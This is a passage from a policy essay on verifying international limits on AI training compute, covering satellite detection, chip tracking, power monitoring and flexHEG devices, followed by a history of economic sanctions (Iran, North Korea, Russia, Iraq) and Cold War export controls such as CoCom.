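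If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 40 megawatts (MW), roughly the average demand of 30,000 American homes. But the state can make the project smaller or harder to see:

| How the state trains the model | Chips per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| One site, 300 days | 9,600 | 14 MW |
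| Ten sites, 100 days | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| One site, 100 days, algorithms ten times as efficient | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| One site, 300 days, algorithms ten times as efficient | 960 | 1.4 MW |

Splitting the work is expensive because chips at different sites exchange data more slowly than chips in the same building. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that a split run on this scale would cost several billion dollars. By comparison, 29,000 chips for a single site would cost about $870 million at $30,000 each.

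If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to a tenth, a state can train an equally capable model with 10^25 FLOP, which the agreement allows. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a run within the limit could then produce what the limit was meant to prevent. Some reasoning models also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research on algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions.

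A lower limit on training compute makes violations harder to find, because a run can exceed it with fewer chips and less power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which limit training compute, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A 100-day run at the highest limit would take about 290,000 chips and 400 MW, while one at the lowest would take 290 chips and 0.4 MW.

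### What outsiders can see

Koonin doubts that states would restrain themselves or that anyone could check whether they had. Nuclear weapons programmes need reactors or enrichment plants, which satellites and air samples can reveal. Germ-weapons programmes leave weaker clues, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences or a campaign to vaccinate the population. He argues that AI development leaves no such clues, because the chips are sold openly and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. In his example, a rented cluster training a model with 70 billion parameters looks the same as one forecasting the weather.

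That model is small by frontier standards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. With 15 trillion tokens, his model would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it in 100 days would require about 1,800 chips and 2.5 MW of power.

Much larger sites are hard to miss. The research institute Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate the power and computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centres. Its directory, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites in August 2026. Images can also expose false or outdated claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with companies' announcements and found inconsistencies.

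However, Epoch AI says it can miss data centres below 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The site in the example would use only 40 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can detect data centres down to about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. A 10 MW data centre can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs an array of cooling towers that would look odd on such a small building. At 1 MW, a data centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12-metre container.

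The 10 MW figure rests on one analysis, in which Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in images. The software found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building, and a state could put the chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines all draw a large, steady current, so electricity records would not be enough to identify a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

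Koonin is therefore right about models like the one in his example. He may also be right about a run of 10^26 FLOP if the state works to conceal it, because 29,000 chips fall within that range. But he is wrong about the largest projects, because Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, and 200,000 chips would need about 280 MW.

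If satellites are the only source of evidence, his comparison with weather forecasting holds for a building of any size, because satellites show the building but not the work inside it. To tell training from forecasting, inspectors need access to the site or the chips.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, because a state can spread chips over many small sites but very few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, then return to count the chips and check security cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible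 today.

According to Scher and Thiergart, governments could start these inspections immediately if the inspected states let the inspectors in. Most of the other methods they describe need years of research first.

Chip tracking works much less well for chips already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than thirty simultaneous runs like the one in the example. The danger is smaller than this suggests, because many of these chips probably belong to ordinary businesses and no single state holds them all. But a state that hoarded chips before signing an agreement, or smuggled them in afterwards, would have an advantage that even a perfect register of new chips could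 not remove.

Chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, so a state that extracted the key could answer from one place while the chip worked in another. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips probably need better protection against this.

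### Checking what a data centre runs

The most direct evidence would come from security features inside the chips. Secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved basic software, which could sign a record of the code and data used to produce each model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on encrypted data, so inspectors could test a model without seeing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

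But the state under inspection would control the chips and could take them apart in its own laboratories. Much less capable attackers have broken similar protections. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, so states might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing all 20.2 million would cost about $600 billion.

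Inspectors could instead attach their own devices to the chips. These would be simpler to secure, and technicians could add some to existing data centres. One type records data passing between machines, and another measures power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Accurate monitoring might need a device for every chip, or millions in total. One per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

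Power measurements have produced the most encouraging results so far. In a typical training run, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether an operator could disguise this pattern. The detector caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise went undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it required 93 per cent more computing power to train an equally good model. In the example, the state would need about 56,000 chips instead of 29,000, or 193 days instead of 100.

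A rich state might accept that cost, and it might find a better disguise than the researchers did. A disguise that works one day will often work the next, so the share of runs that escape detection for two days is probably higher than the one in 49 expected if each day gave the detector an independent chance.

Other researchers have measured individual chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current that an NVIDIA H200 drew while it ran different kinds of work. In some recordings, the researchers hid bursts of training inside work declared as serving (answering users' requests). Others can use these recordings to test their detectors on data from real hardware, but a single chip cannot reproduce the behaviour of a large data centre.

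Inspectors who detected a training run would still need to check whether it was legal, which they could do by repeating part of the declared work. The state would log its training runs and save intermediate versions of each model. Inspectors would then repeat random segments on trusted computers and compare the results with the state's records, using the same sampling logic as inspectors who count warheads. A state might design its data or code so that a false record passes this test, and researchers do not yet have a complete defence. The two sides would also need a computing centre that both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

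Repeating declared work cannot reveal work that the state left out of its log. Inspectors would therefore compare the total in the log with an estimate, based on sensor readings, of how much computing the chips did. Any error in that estimate leaves room to cheat. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and the estimate may be off by 10 per cent, the operator could divert the equivalent of 10,000 chips without raising suspicion. That is enough to complete the 10^26 FLOP run in about 290 days. Baker and colleagues therefore think that external devices suit an agreement that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

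A limit on the connections between chips would avoid some of these problems. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. Suppose a group produces 100,000 tokens a second, about 0.4 megabytes, and its outside links are limited to ten times that rate. Sending one full update for a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take almost ten hours, and a training run normally needs many thousands of updates. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build such groups with small changes to existing technology. Methods that compress the updates would weaken the limit, so inspectors would have to keep up with research on training models across slow connections.

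*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recorder for all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The recorder would make it harder to send the results of a secret run out over the network, but it would not stop the run itself. People could still hide messages in users' requests to a model, which can contain almost any text. A model also fits on a few disks, so guards would have to look for disks when staff left the building.

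### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, they can ask the operator to switch the chips off, then check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort, since it stays reliable when other monitoring leaves doubt. A shutdown also stops any useful work the chips were doing. An operator might stop a forbidden run before inspectors arrived for a challenge inspection, but it could not easily remove 29,000 chips.

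Insiders can reveal sites that inspectors don't know about, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. An agreement could offer whistleblowers rewards and protection, and give staff regular private meetings with inspectors. Separate interviews might expose contradictions between people who had agreed to lie. Baker and colleagues consider these methods cheap and ready to use, but do not claim to know how well the methods would work against a state that carefully chose and watched its staff.

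An illicit training run spread over many sites would be especially vulnerable to leaks. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a network designed to escape registration needs tens of thousands of separate groups of machines, and technicians have to visit each one. MIRI argues that no state could guarantee that all these technicians would keep quiet.

Secrecy depends heavily on how many people know about a project. Suppose each of them has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of telling an outsider. If 1,000 people know, the chance that nobody talks for a year is below 1 per cent. If only 50 know, the secret has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting two years, which may be long enough to build a site and finish a training run.

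But nobody has measured that 0.5 per cent, and it may be much too high for a dictatorship. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed thousands of people, yet no insider exposed it until 1989. An AI project would also need to stay secret for much less time. As AI systems take over more of the programming, a project will employ fewer people who might expose it.

Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without the suspected state's consent, by recruiting informants, intercepting messages or tracing payments. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* considers financial investigation very well suited to finding training runs split across sites, because somebody has to buy the equipment. It concludes that no single method would defeat a determined state, but a combination could restore the ability to monitor. Baker and colleagues also argue that the methods reinforce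 each other. For instance, to plant a flaw in a chip design, a state would normally need help from people at the manufacturer, any of whom might report it.

Inspectors also have to detect a training run in time. Daley notes that finding it after the state has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Inspectors may get another chance to detect the program when the state uses the model, because running many copies of a large model also takes many chips.

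### Hardware that enforces the rules

An agreement would depend less on timely detection if chips could not be used to break the rules. Researchers have proposed a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in which a small security processor sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed case. The processor can compare the AI chip's memory with the declared work, control which other chips the AI chip connects to, and block forbidden uses. If someone tries to open the case, the device disables the AI chip.

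The device could also make the chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new digital licence. If licences lasted 30 days, a state that diverted 29,000 chips to a secret site could complete less than a third of a 100-day run before the chips stopped working, unless it found a way around the licence requirement.

A country could use the same lock against a rival. If the United States controlled permits for Chinese data centres, it could shut them down in a trade dispute or before a war, and China could do the same to American data centres if it controlled their permits. A hidden flaw in the security processor could allow a similar shutdown even if the written rules forbade it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Governments that remember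 such suspicions will probably distrust security hardware from a rival.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, each side could supply a security processor, and the chip would run only while the two agreed. A secret flaw in one processor would not be enough to break the rules. But either side could stop the chip by making its processor disagree, so this design prevents secret cheating better than it prevents sabotage. Governments could require several parties to approve any shutdown. Baker and colleagues describe a less restrictive version in which a state issues its own permits while inspectors watch, able to detect misuse but not to stop it.

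Inspectors would need to test finished devices even if they trusted the design, because someone might tamper with the devices during manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing one in every 1,000. If a state had corrupted 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them. That might deter a state that needed thousands of corrupted chips to train a model. But one corrupted device may be enough to steal a trained model, and inspectors would have a 0.1 per cent chance of testing it.

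The essay *If you can't trust then verify* says that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms-control talks. A flexHEG is much more complicated than a device for checking missiles, and it would have to sit beside some of the most valuable equipment in the world. The two countries' failure is evidence against a quick agreement on flexHEGs, though neither faced the same pressure to monitor computers.

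Estimates of the time needed are more optimistic. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report, concluded that governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The 2026 tests have made some of the sensors more plausible, but the sensors are still far from equipment that could withstand a hostile state.

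### Deciding how much doubt to accept

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one gave the other side a chance to spy. Daley points out that no technical expert had calculated either number. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept.

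Governments negotiating an AI agreement would have to make similar choices about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents could present every possible way to cheat as proof that the agreement was worthless, as opponents of the nuclear test ban did. Some objections would be sound, and a state that expected a small lead to be decisive would have good reason to demand near-certainty that cheating would be detected. Daley recommends that the two sides test verification equipment together before negotiating, with independent experts trying to defeat it, so that they at least agree on how well it works.

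The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verifying a ban would have required inspectors. An AI agreement on the same principle would cover only training runs too large to hide. It would be much easier to verify than a stricter agreement, but it would permit a growing range of dangerous models as better algorithms allowed developers to train them in smaller runs.

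## Economic sanctions

Inspectors can catch a state breaking an agreement but cannot make it stop. Governments that want to apply pressure without fighting usually turn to economic sanctions, which restrict trade, finance or travel to weaken a target or change its conduct.

Trade sanctions block what a country sells or buys. Financial sanctions freeze its money abroad, stop loans and aid, or shut its banks out of international payments. Secondary sanctions penalise third parties who deal with the target. For example, local law may allow a bank in Dubai to handle Iranian oil money, but the bank will probably refuse if the United States would then cut it off from dollars.

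### From hardship to a concession

*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) describes two ways hardship can produce a concession. The government may decide that its policy is not worth the hardship, or the public may overthrow the government or force it to give in. Either way, whoever decides has to believe that conceding will bring relief.

Suppose a government values a forbidden activity at V, and sanctions cost it C. Let a be the probability that the sanctions continue if it refuses to give way, and b the probability that they continue even if it does. Giving way pays when

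(a − b) × C > V.

If V is 6, C is 10, a is 90 per cent and b is 20 per cent, the left side is 7 and the government should concede. If b rises to 50 per cent, the left side falls to 4, and C would have to exceed 15 before the government should concede. If the government expects sanctions to continue whatever it does, no cost is high enough to make conceding worthwhile.

*The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary by the political scientist Nicholas Miller for the think tank CNAS, argues that the United States has often failed to make its promises of sanctions relief believable. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 in exchange for relief and informal security assurances. Eight years later, the United States backed the NATO air campaign that overthrew Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

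C is also the cost to the people in power, which may be much lower than the cost to the country. Pape points out that governments can find substitutes for lost imports and shift the burden onto their opponents. Nationalism also helps these governments, because many people would rather endure hardship than submit to foreigners.

### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) produced the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and did the same for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so an episode needed at least 3 on both. Sanctions succeeded in 70 of 204 observations, or 34 per cent. The rate was 51 per cent for modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner,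 and 31 per cent for attempts to weaken a country's military.

Pape had already challenged an earlier edition, which claimed that sanctions had succeeded in 40 of 115 cases. He accepted only five of the 40 as successes. In 18 of the others, he found that direct or indirect use of force had settled the matter. In eight there was no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions, and three were unclear.

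Part of this dispute is about definitions. Pape asked what sanctions can achieve without force, while Hufbauer and colleagues also counted cases in which sanctions helped a wider campaign. Their own figures partly support him, since seven of their nine successes against hostile countries involved military force or the threat of it. But Pape's finding that the target conceded nothing in eight of their claimed successes damages their count more, because there the two sides disagree about what happened.

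A larger dataset, presented in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014), covers 1,412 cases, including 567 in which governments threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The success rate across these cases depends on whether negotiated settlements count as successes, and on how one treats cases that were unfinished or had no known outcome.

| Count | Cases | Test of success | Success rate |
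|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 | The sender got at least part of what it wanted, and sanctions clearly contributed | 34% |
| Pape | 115 | The target gave way to sanctions without force | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 | The target gave way in part or in full | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues, loose | 1,024 with known outcomes | The target gave way, or the two sides settled | 56% |

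Almost half of the cases in the larger dataset are trade disputes, which Pape excluded. When a threat persuades a country to lower a tariff, that is weak evidence that sanctions could make it give up a weapon.

### Threats that never become sanctions

Sanctions can also look less effective than they are, because a government that expects them to hurt may give way before anyone imposes them. Suppose ten governments want nuclear weapons, and seven of them depend on American trade and protection. The threat of sanctions deters those seven. The other three start weapons programs, the United States sanctions them, and none gives up. A researcher who studies only the sanctions that were imposed would count three failures and miss the seven governments that the threat deterred.

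The larger dataset contains signs of this selection effect. Of the 576 successes that Morgan and colleagues counted under their looser definition, 262 came at the threat stage. The count also excludes governments that changed their plans before anyone threatened them.

In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against new nuclear weapons programmes much more likely. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) examined the effect using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller found that sanctions after the change failed to stop programmes already under way but deterred other states from starting them. The states that still pursued the bomb were inward-looking regimes with little American trade or protection to lose. Nearly a dozen countries began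 weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple in the following decades, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

Other explanations are possible. Nuclear suppliers tightened their export rules in the same years, and a country under American protection has less need for its own bomb. The effects of protection and sanctions are hard to separate because Washington's threats included withdrawing that protection. But Miller's argument fits Hufbauer and colleagues' finding that sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where the two countries had previously been on cordial terms, compared with 19 per cent where they had been hostile.

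### Iran and the 2015 agreement

The United Nations first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, with little effect. By 2013 Iran had increased its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a few hundred to about 19,000. Sanctions became much heavier in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and a new American law exposed foreign banks to penalties if they dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half and its economy shrank. A similar American law in 1996 had achieved much less, because the United States waived the penalties for European companies and Iran kept its access to Western capital and oil technology.

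In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted. Under the agreement he reached with six powers in 2015, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, gave up almost all its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection. Once the IAEA had confirmed these steps in January 2016, the nuclear sanctions were ended or suspended. Sanctions probably did much to bring about the deal, but the United States also made a concession by accepting that Iran could continue enriching some uranium.

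President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, even though the evidence showed that Iran was complying. European governments wanted trade to continue, but their large companies left Iran rather than risk their American business. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

The 2015 agreement also contained a "snapback" procedure. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran when Britain, France and Germany began the procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China said they would not recognise them.

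In June 2026, during a war with Iran, Trump signed an initial deal that required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and allowed it to sell oil freely right away, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the United States would waive its sanctions but not permanently end them. Economic relief also depended on a deeply divided UN Security Council, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026).

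The relief did not last. In late August, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a campaign to block all the revenue that funds the Iranian government. His department suspended permits even for some university and sports exchanges, and in September it adopted a presumption against granting new permits, according to Libnanews' *Sanctions against Iran* (2026). By November, according to The Business Times' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026), Iran was refusing to discuss its nuclear programme until it had verified that Washington had met certain conditions. Iran's conditions included an end to the American naval blockade, a waiver for oil sales and the cancellation of the new sanctions. By then Iran had twice lost promised relief, so it had good reason not to concede first.

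In December Bessent said that Iran had cut government workers' pay by 30 per cent and that Tehran had blackouts of up to two hours a day, according to a Bulgarian report, *Светлините в цялата страна се гасят* (2026). He had an interest in making the sanctions look effective, and the war and blockade must have caused some of the damage. Even if his figures are right, they measure only hardship, and Iran had not yet conceded.

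### North Korea, which kept its weapons

The United States had less to threaten North Korea with, because the two countries hardly traded. The most successful attempt to restrain North Korea's nuclear programme before its first bomb test was a 1994 agreement that relied heavily on inducements. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years in return for promised benefits, including an easing of sanctions. The United States repeatedly delayed these benefits, North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium, and the agreement collapsed.

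Financial sanctions affected North Korea more than another trade ban would have. In 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering North Korean money. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million, and banks elsewhere closed North Korean accounts for fear of similar treatment. But North Korea responded by boycotting disarmament talks, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear bomb.

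In 2016 and 2017, after further tests, the Security Council banned most of North Korea's exports. China, which accounted for nearly all its trade, voted in favour, and official trade between the two fell sharply. North Korea kept its weapons and found money elsewhere. In 2025 the FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange. In 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

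A major power can undermine sanctions by helping the target. In the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, episodes with such help lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with under six for the rest. Long episodes are also more likely to attract a helper, so the help does not explain the whole difference.

### Russia and trade through third countries

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system and stopped selling Russia many goods. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by less than 2 per cent, then grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years and about 1 per cent in 2025. These figures understate the harm to ordinary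 Russians, because weapons made for the war count as output but do not raise living standards.

Russia adapted partly by shifting its trade to other countries. Western goods reached it through Turkey, Kyrgyzstan, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong. China sold it cars, machine tools and electronics, and India became one of the largest buyers of its oil. When Western countries tried to limit the price of that oil, Russia assembled a fleet of old tankers that did not need Western insurance.

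Secondary sanctions made trade with Russia harder. In December 2023, President Biden threatened to punish foreign banks that helped finance Russia's arms industry. Many Chinese and Turkish banks then delayed or refused payments from Russia, even though their governments had not joined the sanctions. Traders turned to smaller banks and middlemen, who charged more.

Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose the heaviest sanctions at once, before the target can adjust. In their data, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones lasted 8.4 years. Europe needed Russian gas in 2022, so it tightened its sanctions in stages over several years, which gave Russia time to find other buyers and suppliers.

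By early 2026 the sanctions had not made Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but they may have reduced the number of weapons it could build. Pape calls an attempt to reduce a country's military production economic warfare, and would judge it by that production rather than by whether the country changed its policy.

### Who pays: Iraq in the 1990s

Hufbauer and colleagues describe the UN sanctions on Iraq, which began in August 1990, as the most comprehensive since the Second World War. The sanctions cost so much that the researchers excluded Iraq from their average costs. A 1999 survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government indicated that the death rate of young children in most of the country had more than doubled. UNICEF estimated that half a million fewer children would have died if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

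Surveys after Saddam's fall found no such rise in child mortality, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that his government had manipulated the earlier results. The number of deaths is therefore uncertain, but the sanctions destroyed many people's incomes and delayed repairs to water and sewage plants that bombing had damaged in 1991.

From late 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine. Saddam's government handed out the rations in most of the country, which made people more dependent on it. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker found that the government also took about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks. Saddam did not need Iraqis' votes, so their hardship gave them little power over him. Across the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, sanctions succeeded against 28 per cent of autocracies and 47 per cent of democracies.

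The sanctions on Iraq limited the money and parts Saddam had for weapons. But they outlasted his weapons programmes, and because American officials wanted him out of power, he had reason to doubt that cooperating with inspectors would bring relief.

Sanctions on particular leaders or companies do less harm to the public but seem to work less often. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the success rate of most targeted sanctions at about 20 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions.

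### Sanctions over AI

A threat of sanctions over AI would probably work best on countries that need American chips, cloud services and military protection, and have not yet built anything forbidden. A Gulf state considering whether to host a secret data centre, for example, would have to weigh the possible loss of its chip supply. Miller thinks American threats deterred similar states from seeking nuclear weapons. A coalition would help, since Morgan and colleagues found that 51 per cent of multilateral sanctions succeeded, compared with 31 per cent of unilateral ones.

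China would be a much harder target. In the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the economy of the country imposing sanctions was typically about 105 times as large as the target's. America's economy is less than twice the size of China's. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of national income a year, which for an economy of $20 trillion would be $660 billion. Sanctions would also hurt China's trading partners, many of which would refuse to take part. American controls on chip sales to China are less ambitious, because they aim mainly to slow its progress.

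A large target can also retaliate. Iran has restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and says it will continue until the United States lifts its blockade and sanctions, according to *Iran Finds Ways to Cooperate With Neighbors Without Harming Them From Sanctions* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. China refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. When it restricted their export in 2025, the United States agreed to a truce and suspended some of its own measures.

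The United States seems even harder to sanction. The Netherlands and Taiwan are home to companies that the American AI industry cannot do without, but both rely on American military protection. The European Union could close its market to American developers, but its own companies would lose software they depend on.

Sanctions are also slow. The average successful sanctions episode lasted more than four years, while a large training run may take 100 days. Sanctions that began when inspectors detected the run would almost certainly come too late to stop it, though they could make the next one harder. The threat of sanctions would have to deter the state from starting the run.

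Governments can also sanction an AI company directly. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, a Chinese firm it accused of developing facial recognition to identify Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. SenseTime denied the accusation and postponed its stock-market listing, but within three weeks it had raised about $740 million, much of it from Chinese state-backed investors. A developer that relied on foreign chips and customers would find those harder to replace. But sanctions could not retrieve copies of any model weights it had already released.

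Any of these targets would also want to know how to get the sanctions lifted. The 2015 agreement with Iran tied relief to steps that inspectors could confirm, and a similar agreement on AI would need reliable verification methods, which do not yet exist. If Chinese leaders believe that Washington will try to hold back their AI industry whatever they do, a promise of relief gives them no reason to accept a limit.

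## Export controls, from Cold War machine tools to AI chips

Most sanctions try to change a government's mind. An export control can succeed without doing that, because it aims to keep a particular capability out of a rival's hands, or at least to delay it. A working control has five parts:

1. The government lists an item, usually by a technical measure such as a chip's speed.
2. Anyone who wants to sell the item to certain countries or customers must apply for a licence, which officials can grant, limit or refuse.
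3. The exporter has to find out who will really use the item, and officials may visit the buyer afterwards to see whether it is still there.
4. Courts and regulators punish exporters who sell without a licence or lie to get one.
5. Other countries that make the item restrict it too, so the buyer cannot simply change supplier.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on dual-use technology. Individuals who break the law can go to prison for up to 20 years, while companies usually pay fines. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than double Seagate's profit on the sales. As with Boeing's fines, a penalty of that size deters only companies that think they will probably have to pay it.

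### Few suppliers and slow substitutes

A control needs a chokepoint, meaning that few suppliers make the item and a buyer cannot quickly replace it. Suppose a country needs 100 units a year and can make 20 itself. If its output grows by 50 per cent a year, it will meet its own needs in about four years. But if its needs also grow, by 40 per cent a year, catching up takes about 23 years. With home supply S growing at rate g, and need N growing at rate h, the gap lasts

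t = ln(N/S) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + h)) years,

and it never closes if needs grow at least as fast as supply. A control therefore buys more time when the technology is advancing quickly.

An export control can hurt the country that imposes it if that country doesn't control a chokepoint. In 1998 the US Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, because it feared that American firms had helped China improve its rockets. European manufacturers could already build satellites, and they began to sell models with no American parts, known as "ITAR-free" after the American arms regulations. A former congressman who voted for the measure argued in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the measure gave competitors a reason to build satellites without the United States. Congress passed a law loosening the rules at the end of 2012.

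### CoCom and the Soviet propellers

During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris from 1950 to 1994. CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors. Its members, which by the end included Japan, Australia and most of NATO, agreed on lists of goods to control and enforced them under their own laws. Any member could veto an exception to the lists.

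The members often disagreed, because Washington wanted longer control lists than the countries that traded more with the Soviet bloc. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European firms from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave up after five months.

CoCom's best-known failure involved two companies in allied countries. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard four large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model.

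An employee of the trading company that had arranged the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials asked Toshiba Machine about the report, which the company denied, and did nothing more until the United States pressed them with more evidence. In 1988 a Tokyo court gave two executives suspended sentences and fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, or about $16,000, for a contract worth about $17 million. Congress responded much more harshly, barring Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years. By then the parent company's chairman and president had resigned.

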